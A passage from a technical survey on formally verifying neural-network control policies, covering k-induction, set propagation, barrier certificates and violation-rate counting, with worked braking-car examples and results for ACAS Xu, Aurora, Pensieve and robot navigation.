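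**Comparison with gradient attacks.** A gradient attack starts from one input and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that most favours the unwanted action. This form of falsification is much faster than a solver but cannot prove a requirement. On the collision requirements, the attack found 1,421 violations and the solver Marabou found 2,126. The attack found 88% of the known violations for policies trained with Reinforce, but 58% for PPO and 53% for DDQN. A developer relying on the attack would have concluded that DDQN was much safer than Reinforce, although the solver found almost the same number of violations for both. The attack was fairly weak, with 40 steps from a single starting point at the centre of the region. Repeating it from many random points would probably have found more violations.

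The team also ran policies on the physical robot and reports that those the solver had flagged showed the unwanted behaviour. A short video shows some of the collisions and loops, but the paper does not give the number of trials, so it is unclear how reliably a counterexample predicts failure on the real robot.

### Choosing an action when the sensors are noisy

A verifier can warn that sensor noise might change a robot's decision, but the robot must still choose an action. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents CARRL, a method that uses bounds on a trained network's outputs to choose the action as well. The network estimates the value of each action, meaning the expected return after taking it.

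The user states how far each sensor reading could be from the truth. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's value over every state within that range, and takes the action with the highest lower bound. Suppose a robot estimates from its readings that going straight is worth 0.8 and turning 0.7. Within the possible sensor error, going straight could be worth anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and turning from 0.6 to 0.75. An ordinary policy would go straight, but CARRL would turn because turning has the higher lower bound.

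The lower bound comes from linear bound propagation. For each action, the method replaces the network with a linear function that never exceeds it within the noise range, with slopes A₁, …, Aₙ and constant c. If reading sᵢ can be wrong by up to εᵢ, the lowest value of that function is

```
(A₁s₁ + … + Aₙsₙ + c) − (ε₁|A₁| + … + εₙ|Aₙ|)
```

The first bracket is the function's value at the observed state, and the second is the most that noise can subtract from it. This takes little computation. In a pedestrian-avoidance simulation, choosing an action took 1.85 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for the ordinary policy.

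CARRL also gives a certificate, which is a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the true state. The limit is the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one, which in the example is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The limit holds only if the noise stays within the stated range and the network's value estimates are correct, so the certificate does not prove that the robot will avoid a collision.

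Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on three tasks. In cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the ordinary policy scored the maximum of 200 with perfect readings and 105 when an adversary altered them by up to 0.075. CARRL restored the score to 200 with an assumed error of 0.1. In the pedestrian simulation, it reduced collisions under both random noise and deliberate attacks. In the video game Pong, an adversary shifted the image of the ball by up to seven pixels, and CARRL did best when the assumed shift roughly matched the real one.

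Assuming too much noise made performance worse. In the pedestrian task, reward dropped significantly once the assumed error exceeded about 0.2, and at 2.0 the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. One reason is that the computed bounds become looser as the assumed error grows. In one example, the lowest sampled value was 0.3, while the computed lower bound was 0.16. Excessive caution also took the robot into situations unlike those in its training, and the value estimates are less reliable in such situations. Tighter bounds made little difference for assumed errors below 0.1, where a slower and more precise method chose the same action over 99% of the time.

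### Reading UNSAT, SAT and timeout

An UNSAT result applies only within the query's bounds. The proof for an intruder approaching head-on starts at 1,500 feet, so it does not cover one at 1,400. Correct single decisions also do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most work on ACAS Xu checks the networks in isolation, although the system is meant to prevent collisions. They analysed the network together with the motion of the aircraft and found it unsafe, even with perfect sensors, instant response to advisories and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

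A **SAT** answer does not show whether the bad input can occur in operation. Amir and colleagues argue that a robot without a map can encounter any combination of sensor readings, so they rule none out. This assumption is reasonable for a laser sensor in an unknown room, but less so when readings are closely linked, as an aircraft's speed and its recent change in position are. The violation rate separately measures the size of the failing region. After a SAT answer, engineers usually try to reproduce the failure in simulation or on the real system. If the input is impossible, they can add a constraint to P that excludes it and run the query again.

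**A timeout** leaves open whether the requirement holds. In the robot study, 9.6% of all queries timed out, all of them 12-step queries. Amir and colleagues excluded these when they calculated that 44.8% of DDQN's answered full-circle queries found a violation, compared with 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO. But more than half of the DDQN queries (270 of 520) had no answer, so the true figure for DDQN could be anywhere from 22% to 73%. The range is 24% to 46% for Reinforce and 11% to 24% for PPO. We therefore can't tell from these data whether DDQN or Reinforce is more prone to this fault, and there is a small chance that PPO is as bad as DDQN. Splitting the input region into smaller queries or using a smaller network can reduce timeouts.

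### Who sets the bounds, and what can go wrong

The people who run the solver usually choose P and Q, and a convenient choice can make a policy look safer than it is. One defence is to base the numbers on the equipment. Amir and colleagues based their distances on the robot's size and the length of its steps. Everett and colleagues suggest using the error figures in a sensor's data sheet. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of single readings fall within two standard deviations, but two independent readings both do so only about 91% of the time.

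Another option is to cover the whole input space, so that nobody has to choose which situations to query. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a system that keeps part of the ACAS Xu decision table alongside the network. The system divides all possible inputs into boxes along the table's grid lines, and a verification tool checks whether the network's possible advisories in each box agree with the table. This approach requires a trusted table, which most learned policies lack.

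**Misstated requirements.** A requirement that is too strict produces counterexamples, and someone who examines them can see the mistake, as happened with the 35 violations that Katz and colleagues later accepted. A requirement that is too weak is more dangerous because it produces UNSAT, which leaves no counterexample to examine. The margin in the robot study has this effect, although Amir and colleagues chose it deliberately and disclosed it. Comparing the network with the original table avoids the problem for ACAS Xu. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network with an exact compression of the table, using diagrams of yes-or-no decisions, so there is no approximation error to look for. The method can also check operational requirements directly on the compressed table.

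**Rounding error.** Exact arithmetic would eliminate rounding error, but Katz and colleagues say it is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex instead measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots, the basic steps of the simplex method, and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. Most runs needed two rebuilds or fewer. A SAT answer is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample, so the main concern is a false UNSAT. Katz and colleagues proposed repeating the final calculation in exact arithmetic or producing a checkable proof. Marabou now produces such proofs, called certificates.

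Networks with few inputs allow a simpler solution. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding every input to a grid and then running the network on every grid point. This method uses no solver, so solver rounding cannot affect the result. The aircraft must round its sensor readings the same way in flight, and the number of grid points grows too quickly for the method to work with more than a few inputs.

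### Defects and failure rates

Single-decision queries can prove whether a policy has a specific defect, but not how often the policy fails in use. Over 96% of the robot policies had a collision defect, yet every one of them had succeeded in at least 96% of its training episodes. Both figures can be true because the solver returns SAT if there is even one bad state anywhere in the region, while the success rate depends on the states the robot actually visits.

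Amir and colleagues caution that PPO's lower number of violations does not necessarily mean that its policies perform better, only that they are more robust in unusual situations. Tools such as whiRL can check whether a sequence of decisions leads to failure. To estimate how often that happens, an engineer also needs to know how likely each situation is.

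## Case studies that check whole runs

Adding a model of the car's motion to the braking controller example shows that a wrong decision doesn't always cause a crash and that a correct one can come too late to prevent it. Suppose the distance d falls by 0.2v in each step. If the car goes, it keeps its speed. If it brakes, its speed drops to 0 at the end of the step. The car crashes when d reaches 0.

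From d = 0.4 and v = 0.5, the car goes when it should brake. The distance falls to 0.3, where braking scores 0.4 and going scores 0.3, so the car now brakes and stops at 0.2. From d = 0.05 and v = 1, the car brakes as required and still crashes, because it travels 0.2 before the brakes take effect. Going would have covered the same distance in that step, so no policy could have prevented the crash.

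The policy has a fault at low speeds that the earlier queries did not detect. At v = 0.1, the brake score never exceeds 0.2 and the go score is at least 0.3, so the car never brakes. Starting from d = 1, it moves 0.02 closer in each step and hits the obstacle after 50 steps. The earlier proof for close obstacles covered only speeds of at least 0.5.

### Bounded model checking

To check whole runs, an engineer describes the policy and its environment together as a transition system. This consists of a set of states, a set I of starting states, and a transition relation T, where T(x, x′) means that the system can move from state x to state x′ in one step. For the braking car, T is:

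```
d′ = d − 0.2v,  and
either  go > brake  and  v′ = v
or      go ≤ brake  and  v′ = 0
```

Each state of the car has exactly one successor. Most real environments can respond to an action in several ways, and T then allows several successors.

Bounded model checking looks for a bad state among the first k states of a run. If B(x) means that x is bad, the query is:

```
I(x₁)  and  T(x₁, x₂)  and … and  T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ)
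       and  (B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ))
```

For the slow car that starts at d = 1, the query is UNSAT for every k up to 50 and SAT at k = 51.

### k-induction

k-induction can prove that a bad state never occurs, however long the run. It needs two UNSAT answers. The base case is the bounded query above, which shows that the first k states of every run are good. The induction step looks for k good states in a row that lead to a bad one:

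```
T(x₁, x₂)  and … and  T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁)
and  not B(x₁)  and … and  not B(xₖ)  and  B(xₖ₊₁)
```

Here x₁ can be any state, not just a starting state. If both answers are UNSAT, no run contains a bad state. The base case shows that at least k good states would have to come before the first bad one, and the induction step shows that k good states in a row are never followed by a bad one.

If the base case is SAT, the policy has a real failure. The induction step can be SAT without one, because its sequence may begin in a state that no run reaches. For example, if cars start with d between 0.4 and 1 and v between 0.5 and 1, the solver with k = 1 can return d = 0.05 and v = 1, which leads to a crash. To reach that state, a car would have had to go at d = 0.25 and v = 1, but the policy brakes there. Setting k = 2 removes this counterexample, but the solver can still return a slow car, such as one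 with v = 0.1 at d = 0.04. For any larger k, it can return a car that starts further away or moves even more slowly, so the induction step stays SAT however large k is.

### Invariants

Cars from these starting states keep their initial speed until they stop, so v is always either 0 or at least 0.5, but the solver isn't given this condition. If the engineer adds it to every state, the induction step becomes UNSAT at k = 2. A car that is about to crash must be moving, so it moved at the same speed in the previous step. Before that step, d was at most 0.4v, so v − d was at least 0.6v, which is at least 0.3. The policy brakes whenever v − d is at least 0.15, so the car would have braked then. The base case also holds, because d is at least 0.4 in the first state and at least 0.2 in the second, so these cars never crash.

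The added condition is an invariant, meaning that it holds in every starting state and no transition can break it. An invariant that also excludes every bad state is a proof by itself:

```
I(x)                    implies  Inv(x)
Inv(x) and T(x, x′)     implies  Inv(x′)
Inv(x)                  implies  not B(x)
```

For the braking car, one such invariant is "d > 0.2v, and v is either 0 or at least 0.25". Checking it takes only one copy of the policy network, however long the run, because each condition involves at most one transition. Finding an invariant is much harder than checking one, and Amir and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

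### Proving that something eventually happens

The requirements so far are safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens. If G(x) means that x is a good state, the solver looks for k consecutive states without one:

```
T(x₁, x₂)  and … and  T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ)
and  not G(x₁)  and … and  not G(xₖ)
```

An UNSAT answer means that any k consecutive states include at least one good state. This query needs no base case because it covers k consecutive states anywhere in a run.

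Amir and colleagues built whiRL 2.0 to run these checks, with Marabou as the solver. For a given k, it first uses bounded model checking to look for a failure and then k-induction to look for a proof. If neither gives an answer, it increases k by 1 and repeats both steps. The earlier version of whiRL had only bounded model checking, so it could find failures but could rarely prove there were none.

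### The Aurora congestion controller

Aurora's network has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs and one output. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. The inputs are three measurements for each of the last ten rate decisions:

- The latency gradient is how quickly packet delays are rising or falling.
- The latency ratio is the average delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far.
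- The sending ratio is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive.

Each step replaces the three oldest numbers with three new ones. Consecutive states therefore share 27 of their 30 inputs, and whiRL uses this overlap to reduce the search.

A congestion controller should recover from any situation, so Amir and colleagues treat every state as a starting state. Every bad state is then reachable by definition, so safety queries about Aurora only need to check single decisions. Earlier work had already used such a query to show that Aurora violates the requirement never to lower its rate under excellent conditions. Liveness properties have to be checked over several decisions, and the team proved two that the first version of whiRL couldn't settle.

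whiRL proved that Aurora eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent. The proof finished within seconds at k = 2, so any two consecutive decisions under these conditions include at least one increase. whiRL also proved that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor. This proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer. It shows that any five consecutive decisions under poor conditions include at least one cut.

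The formal version of this property defines "poor" narrowly. The sending ratio must be at least 2, meaning packets leave at least twice as fast as they arrive, and delays must stay steady and close to their minimum. This happens in networks with very little buffer space, which drop excess packets instead of queueing them. The proof does not cover congestion that shows up as growing delays.

### Searching for the point where the answer flips

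Since Aurora can lower its rate under excellent conditions, Amir and colleagues used binary search to find out by how much. Suppose the search begins with outputs between −8 and 0. whiRL checks whether the output can be −4 or lower. If the answer is UNSAT, the limit lies between −4 and 0, and the next query uses −2. If it is SAT, the next query uses −6. The search stops when the remaining range is narrower than a precision the user chooses. The search took a few seconds and gave a guaranteed limit on how far one decision can cut the rate.

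The team also searched for a sending ratio above which Aurora always lowers its rate when delays are low. The user sets an upper limit on the ratio, and the search finds a lower limit such that Aurora lowers its rate whenever all ten recent ratios lie between the two.

They repeated this search on several Aurora agents, all trained on the same data to a similar average reward. For some agents, only the spread of the ratios mattered, and these agents failed to cut the rate only when the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest. For others, the absolute values mattered. These agents always cut the rate when every ratio was below some fixed value, but did not always do so when the permitted range extended slightly above it. This difference was not visible in the average reward, but it would matter on a network unlike those used in training.

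Amir and colleagues call these limits invariants, but each one describes a single decision. It applies throughout a run only if the measurements stay within the ranges in the query.

### Pensieve and DeepRM

Pensieve, the video-streaming controller, chooses among six resolutions based on the last eight downloads. Videos end, so every run is finite and all the requirements are safety properties. The first version of whiRL had found that Pensieve can fail to raise the resolution when downloads are fast. It had found no counterexample to the requirement that Pensieve lower the resolution when downloads are slow, but could not prove that requirement either.

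whiRL 2.0 proved this requirement in about 20 minutes with k = 1, under several assumptions. Each chunk contains 4 seconds of video and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, so the viewer watches it no more slowly than the next one arrives. The buffer holds 4 seconds of video. All eight recent downloads took the same time, and the team checked these times in steps of 0.1 seconds, which gives 111 values. The last chunk was in the second-lowest resolution, and the formal property says only that the highest resolution is not Pensieve's first choice for the next one. The proof therefore rules out a jump to the top resolution on a steadily slow connection. It doesn't cover a connection whose speed varies, and it does not show that Pensieve lowers the resolution.

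DeepRM assigns computing jobs to a cluster with 10 processors and 10 units of memory. At each step it either starts one of five queued jobs or waits. Earlier checks had shown that it never prefers to wait when the cluster is empty and the queue is full of small jobs, which is the correct behavior. They had also found cases in which it tried to start a job when no resources were free.

Amir and colleagues then let the inputs for the cluster's load take any value. Within seconds, whiRL proved that DeepRM ranks starting job 2 above waiting whenever all five jobs are identical. This bias produced the correct behaviour on an empty cluster as a side effect, and it made the failures on a full cluster systematic. An engineer who saw only one counterexample might have thought the failure was rare.

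Of all these results, only the two liveness proofs for Aurora cover more than one decision. The Pensieve and DeepRM proofs are single-decision checks.

### Grouping states with predicates

In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) check runs of unlimited length by grouping states. Their method applies to planning problems in which every state variable is a bounded integer and known rules describe what each action does, including actions with several possible outcomes.

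The method groups states using a list of predicates, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. States that make the same predicates true form one group, called an abstract state. The method adds a transition from group A to group A′ if the policy's action in some state in A leads to a state in A′. The policy is safe if no path leads from a group with a starting state to a group with an unsafe state.

For example, suppose x and y range from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and one action lowers x by 1 whenever x ≥ y. This action can make the predicate false only if x = y beforehand. If the policy never picks the action when x = y, the action has no transition from x ≥ y to x < y.

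Each test for a transition is a solver query that includes the whole policy network. To speed up these queries, Vinzent and colleagues first let the variables take fractional values, so that Marabou can solve them. An UNSAT answer means that the transition does not exist. If Marabou returns a state with a fractional value such as x = 2.5, the method splits the query into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 and tries again. On four sets of planning problems, the approach could outperform both listing every reachable state and checking runs up to a fixed length.

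A path between groups may not correspond to any real run. A run may enter a group at a state that lacks the next transition, even though another state in the group has it. Or the run may reach a state where the transition is possible but the policy chooses a different action. In the 2022 version, the user had to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. When their tool finds an unsafe path that matches no real run, it adds predicates to separate the states that caused the false alarm, then searches again. In their experiments, which included the general-purpose model checker nuXmv, only their tool proved any policies safe.

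In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to choose better predicates by finding which variables affect the policy's decision, using the same kind of query used for abductive explanations. This sometimes sped up verification, but no version was best overall.

"Safe" here means only that the policy never reaches an unsafe state. If the policy chooses an action that is impossible in its current state, the run stops without counting as a failure, so a policy that gets stuck immediately would pass.

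### Propagating sets of states through the control loop

Set propagation is the usual approach for robots and vehicles with continuous motion. A verification tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the policy network's outputs over that set, and uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

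The computed sets are usually too large, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose the braking car starts with v = 0.5 and d between 0.3 and 0.4. If d is at most 0.35, the car brakes and stops. Otherwise it goes once, then brakes and stops. Both cases are safe. After the first step, d lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and v is either 0 or 0.5. A tool that stores its sets as boxes has to include every v from 0 to 0.5. The box now contains slow cars that never brake, and reaches the obstacle within a few steps. A tool that kept stopped and moving cars in separate boxes would avoid this false alarm, but would have to track more sets.

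Manganaris and colleagues describe how later tools reduced the error. Early methods bounded the network's outputs with boxes. Sherlock instead approximates the network with a polynomial, which preserves more of the relationship between inputs and outputs. ReachNN uses a different family of polynomials that depends less on the network's activation function. NNV lets users choose among several kinds of sets. These methods still need a highly accurate, deterministic model of the system, and they have mostly worked on small simulated problems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

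A tool can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which a failure is possible. This is more useful for a robot in operation, which can compare its current state with the result. A common version of this method divides the state space into a grid, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Proofs with no time limit

Set propagation normally stops after a fixed number of steps. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, removed this limit by looking for sets the system can never leave. Their method builds a region that contains the starting states and all their possible successors. If the region contains no unsafe state, it is an invariant and the system is safe forever. They point out that such a proof also shows whether the policy still works beyond the length of its training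 episodes.

The regions are template polyhedra, which have flat sides facing in directions fixed in advance. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines them as follows. For a set of states A and a list of directions Δ, the template polyhedron contains every state s that satisfies

```
δ · s  ≤  the largest value of δ · a for any a in A,   for every δ in Δ
```

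Boxes are the special case in which each side bounds a single variable. The braking car's limit, d > 0.2v, is a slanted line, so a box can only approximate it, while a template with a direction perpendicular to that line can represent it exactly. Bacci and colleagues compute the polyhedra with mixed-integer programming and interval arithmetic. Their method handles ReLU networks and motion that follows linear, piecewise linear or more complex equations, including polynomials.

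The four approaches differ in what they assume and in how they can raise a false alarm:

| Approach | Environment model | Length of run covered | Source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-induction (whiRL 2.0) | Constraints on which states can follow each other | Unlimited | Sequences that begin in unreachable states |
| Predicate abstraction | Known rules over bounded whole numbers | Unlimited | Groups that mix reachable and unreachable states, or states where the policy acts differently |
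| Set propagation | Known equations of motion, usually deterministic | Usually a fixed number of steps | Sets that are too large, with errors that can grow at each step |
| Template polyhedra | Known equations of motion | Unlimited | Polyhedra that include unreachable states |

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate is a function that assigns each state a number, and these numbers prove a property of every run. A barrier function B proves safety because it is negative in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and no run can take it from negative to positive. For the fast braking cars, 0.2v − d is a barrier function. A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at its target, because V decreases along every run until the system gets there.

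For complex systems, researchers often train a second neural network as the certificate. Manganaris and colleagues warn that training does not guarantee a valid certificate, because it checks the conditions only on sampled runs. A solver can search for states where the conditions fail, and the developer can then use those states to improve the certificate. Marzari and colleagues observe that using a neural network as the certificate only shifts the verification problem, because that network must also be verified.

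*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) extends certificates to systems with random disturbances. The certificate is a function that is at most 1 in every starting state and at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1. Its expected value falls at each step until the system reaches its target. A high λ makes it unlikely that a run will reach an unsafe state, so the certificate guarantees a minimum probability of success. The method trains the policy and its certificate together, so it does not apply directly to an already trained policy. It also requires a known model of the system, including the random disturbances.

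### Recent work

Researchers test their tools on different systems, so no recent method for whole runs can fairly be called the strongest. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2026), Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extend predicate abstraction from systems with several possible outcomes to systems in which each outcome has a probability. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Hu, Yang and colleagues for verifying learned barrier functions, which serve as certificates, but they still describe scalability as the main obstacle for multi-step verification.

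### What the proofs inherit from the environment model

The braking cars that start with d between 0.4 and 1 and v between 0.5 and 1 never crash, according to the proof above. That proof assumes that braking stops the car within one step. Suppose each braking step only halves the speed, and the car again starts at d = 0.4 and v = 0.5:

| Step | d | v | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | go |
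| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | brake |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | go |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | go |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | brake |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.125 | go |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.125 | go |
| – | 0 | 0.125 | crash |

The policy is unchanged, and the solver made no mistake. The weaker brakes produce a slow car, which the policy never learned to stop.

A safety proof carries over to the real system if the model allows everything the real system can do. The model may also allow things that never happen, although these can cause false alarms. Aurora's proofs are fairly robust in this respect because they place few restrictions on the network, such as a particular link speed or amount of competing traffic. However, they assume that network conditions stay excellent or poor, and Aurora's own decisions can change those conditions, since raising the sending rate for long enough will congest any network. Set propagation depends more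 heavily on its model because it computes each new state from equations of motion.

Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem. Most methods assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated, but real systems face disturbances and can change over time. Verifying the policy against a range of environments is a partial remedy. If an engineer is unsure how well the car's brakes work, the transition relation can let the speed after braking be anything from 0 to v/2. A bounded check of eight states would then find the crash in the table. For a better policy, an UNSAT answer from k-induction would rule out a crash for every braking outcome in that range.

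## Measuring how much of the state space fails

The query about the braking controller is SAT for the region with distances up to 0.4 and speeds of at least 0.5, but this does not show how much of the region fails. SAT answers therefore help little in choosing among policies that all have faults, as nearly all of Amir and colleagues' 780 robot policies did.

### The violation rate

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, count all the bad inputs instead of asking whether one exists. They express the result as a violation rate:

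```
                  volume of inputs that meet P and whose output meets Q
violation rate =  -----------------------------------------------------
                            volume of inputs that meet P
```

The braking car wrongly goes when v − d is less than 0.15. Within the region, this happens only in a right triangle at the corner d = 0.4, v = 0.5, with two sides of length 0.05. The triangle's area is 0.00125 and the region's is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the violation rate is 0.625%.

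A computer stores each input with a limited number of digits, so a tool can also count individual points. With two decimal places, 15 of the region's 2,091 points (0.72%) fail. With three, 1,275 of 200,901 points (0.63%) fail.

### Why exact counting is hard

Finding one violation is already NP-complete, and counting all of them is #P-hard. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist when each solution is easy to check. The standard example is counting the assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" that must all be true. No known algorithm does this in time polynomial in the formula's length.

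The hardness proof turns any such formula into a ReLU network whose inputs are 0 for false and 1 for true. The example clause becomes

```
1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))
```

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up these values, and Q holds when the total equals the number of clauses. Each satisfying assignment then corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a fast way to count violations would also be a fast way to count assignments.

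Some kinds of approximation are just as hard. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi et al., 2023) notes that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a constant factor of the true count, unless P = NP. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when there are no violations, so it would also answer the original yes-or-no query.

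An estimate with a small absolute error is easy to get, though. An engineer can draw a million random states from the region, run the policy on each, and record the share that fails. For the braking car, this estimate would be within 0.016 percentage points of the true rate about 95% of the time. But sampling cannot prove that the rate is zero. Even if none of the million states fails, the engineer can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.0003%, with 95% confidence.

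### Splitting the region

An exact counter runs two queries on the region. The first looks for an input that violates the requirement. If this query is UNSAT, the whole region is safe. The second looks for an input that meets the requirement. If this query is UNSAT, the whole region is unsafe. If both are SAT, the counter halves the region and repeats the process on each half. Finally, it adds up the volumes of the unsafe pieces.

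For the braking car, the counter can halve the ranges of d and v in turn. Each of the first six halvings produces one half that is entirely safe. The remaining box, with d between 0.35 and 0.4 and v between 0.5 and 0.5625, is 1/64 of the region, so the violation rate is at most 1.6%. Further halving tightens this bound but never finishes, because a finite number of boxes cannot exactly fill a triangle. The counter therefore needs a smallest step size, such as two or three decimal places. At that resolution, its result is exact and needs no confidence level.

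The method is slow even for tiny networks. It took more than three hours on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, and had not finished after 24 hours on one with five inputs.

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a tool called ProVe, which replaces the two queries with interval propagation. ProVe labels a box safe or unsafe if the bounds prove that the label holds throughout the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and checks the pieces, until they reach a minimum size. Because every label is proven, the true violation rate is at least the share of the space labelled unsafe, and at most that share plus the undecided share. After six halvings of the braking region, these limits are 0% and 1.6%.

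### CountingProVe

The 2023 counting study also introduced CountingProVe, which follows one random path through the splits. At each split, it tries to divide its sampled violations about evenly between the two sides, then keeps one side at random with equal probability. After s splits, the remaining box is small enough to count its violations exactly, and CountingProVe multiplies that count by 2ˢ.

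Suppose a region has 12 violating points, and a split puts 8 on one side and 4 on the other. The estimate is then 16 or 8 with equal probability, which averages 12. The average is correct however uneven the split is. To make overestimates less likely, CountingProVe divides each estimate by 2^β, where the user chooses β > 0. The average is now 2^(−β) times the true count. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, the probability that one estimate is too high is below 2^(−β). CountingProVe makes t estimates and keeps the lowest, which is too high only if all of them are. The result is therefore a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt).

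The experiments used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives 99.2% confidence in the lower bound. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Both bounds hold together with a probability of at least 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% the paper states for the interval. A larger β saves time but widens the interval. With β = 1.5 and t = 5, a run took 32 seconds instead of 34 minutes, but the interval for a true rate of 55% was 19% to 84%.

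Marzari and colleagues also tested 34 ACAS Xu networks on the requirement that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory. Each network took about four hours, and the intervals for the violation rate were 2.8 percentage points wide on average. For one network the interval ran from 2.35% to 5.22%. The later study of safe regions tested the same network and requirement on a million random inputs and estimated the rate at 2.65%, with an error of about 0.03 percentage points, in half a second. Plain sampling was therefore faster and far more precise. None of these percentages measures danger, because Katz and colleagues had judged violations of this requirement acceptable.

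Corsi and colleagues report that CountingProVe gives poor estimates when the true rate is below about 1%. In those cases they also ran ProVe or Marabou.

### Boxes checked by sampling

Random sampling estimates the size of an unsafe region but does not map it. An engineer needs to know where the unsafe states are to retrain the policy on them or keep a robot away from them.

ε-ProVe splits the region as ProVe does, but decides each box by running the network on n random points. If all the points are safe, it labels the box safe. If all fail, it labels the box unsafe, and if the results are mixed, it splits the box again. When less than a fraction R of a box is safe, the chance that all n points are safe is below Rⁿ. With R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, that is about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the user can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.5% of each "safe" box is unsafe.

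A 0.5% error matters when the braking car's whole fault covers only 0.625% of its region. The actual errors seem to be much smaller. When Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on 252 safe boxes from one network, only two contained any violations, both at rates below 0.05%.

The paper also guarantees that the safe boxes cover a certain share of the truly safe area. This theorem requires R to exceed 1 minus the fraction of the region's volume that the smallest box occupies. The experiments allowed up to 18 splits, so R would have to be above about 0.999996. They used 0.995, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to the reported results.

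On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes that cover 97.47% of the region, while sampling put the safe share at 99.25%. The boxes underestimate the safe area only slightly, but the 2.53% outside them is more than three times the sampled violation rate of 0.75%.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, developed RF-ProVe to describe a region with fewer boxes. It labels 20,000 random inputs and trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each divide the region differently. Every leaf of a tree is a box. RF-ProVe keeps the leaves in which all the samples have the desired output, then tests each one on

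```
n = ln δ / ln R
```

fresh points and discards it if any point has a different output. With δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, n is 1,379. At least 99.5% of a box that passes then has the desired output, with 99.9% confidence for each box separately.

If a leaf already contains n training samples, RF-ProVe accepts it without testing fresh points. This weakens the guarantee, because training had already fitted the leaf's box to those same samples. Skipping the fresh test raised the error from 0.3% to about 3.5% on two of three control tasks.

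### Regions from linear bounds

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses linear bounds to approximate the set of inputs that lead to a chosen output. A lower bound on the output margin gives an inner region, where every input is certain to have that output. An upper bound gives an outer region that contains every such input. PREMAP tightens both by splitting the input region or separating the two cases of a ReLU. It uses samples to choose the splits, but both regions are proved correct, so they need no confidence level.

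For the braking car, the bounds fix each of the two ReLUs as active or inactive throughout the region, so the linear bounds are exact. The inner and outer regions therefore both match the triangle without splitting.

PREMAP can also prove statements such as "the network gives this output in at least 90% of the region". Zhang and colleagues present a sound and complete procedure for this. The number of pieces an exact map needs may still grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

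*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which answers the yes-or-no query instead of measuring a region. It uses random samples to estimate the ranges of values the network can produce. These estimates are narrower than the ranges a tool can prove, so the linear bounds are tighter. PT-LiRPA can settle some queries on which formal tools fail, but its UNSAT answers hold only with high probability.

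### How the mapping tools compare

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues use results from the RF-ProVe paper to compare an exact method with PREMAP, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine advisories. In Dubin's rejoin, a simulated aircraft has to join another in formation. Coverage is the share of the target region that the tool's pieces cover, and error is the share of those pieces that lies outside the target.

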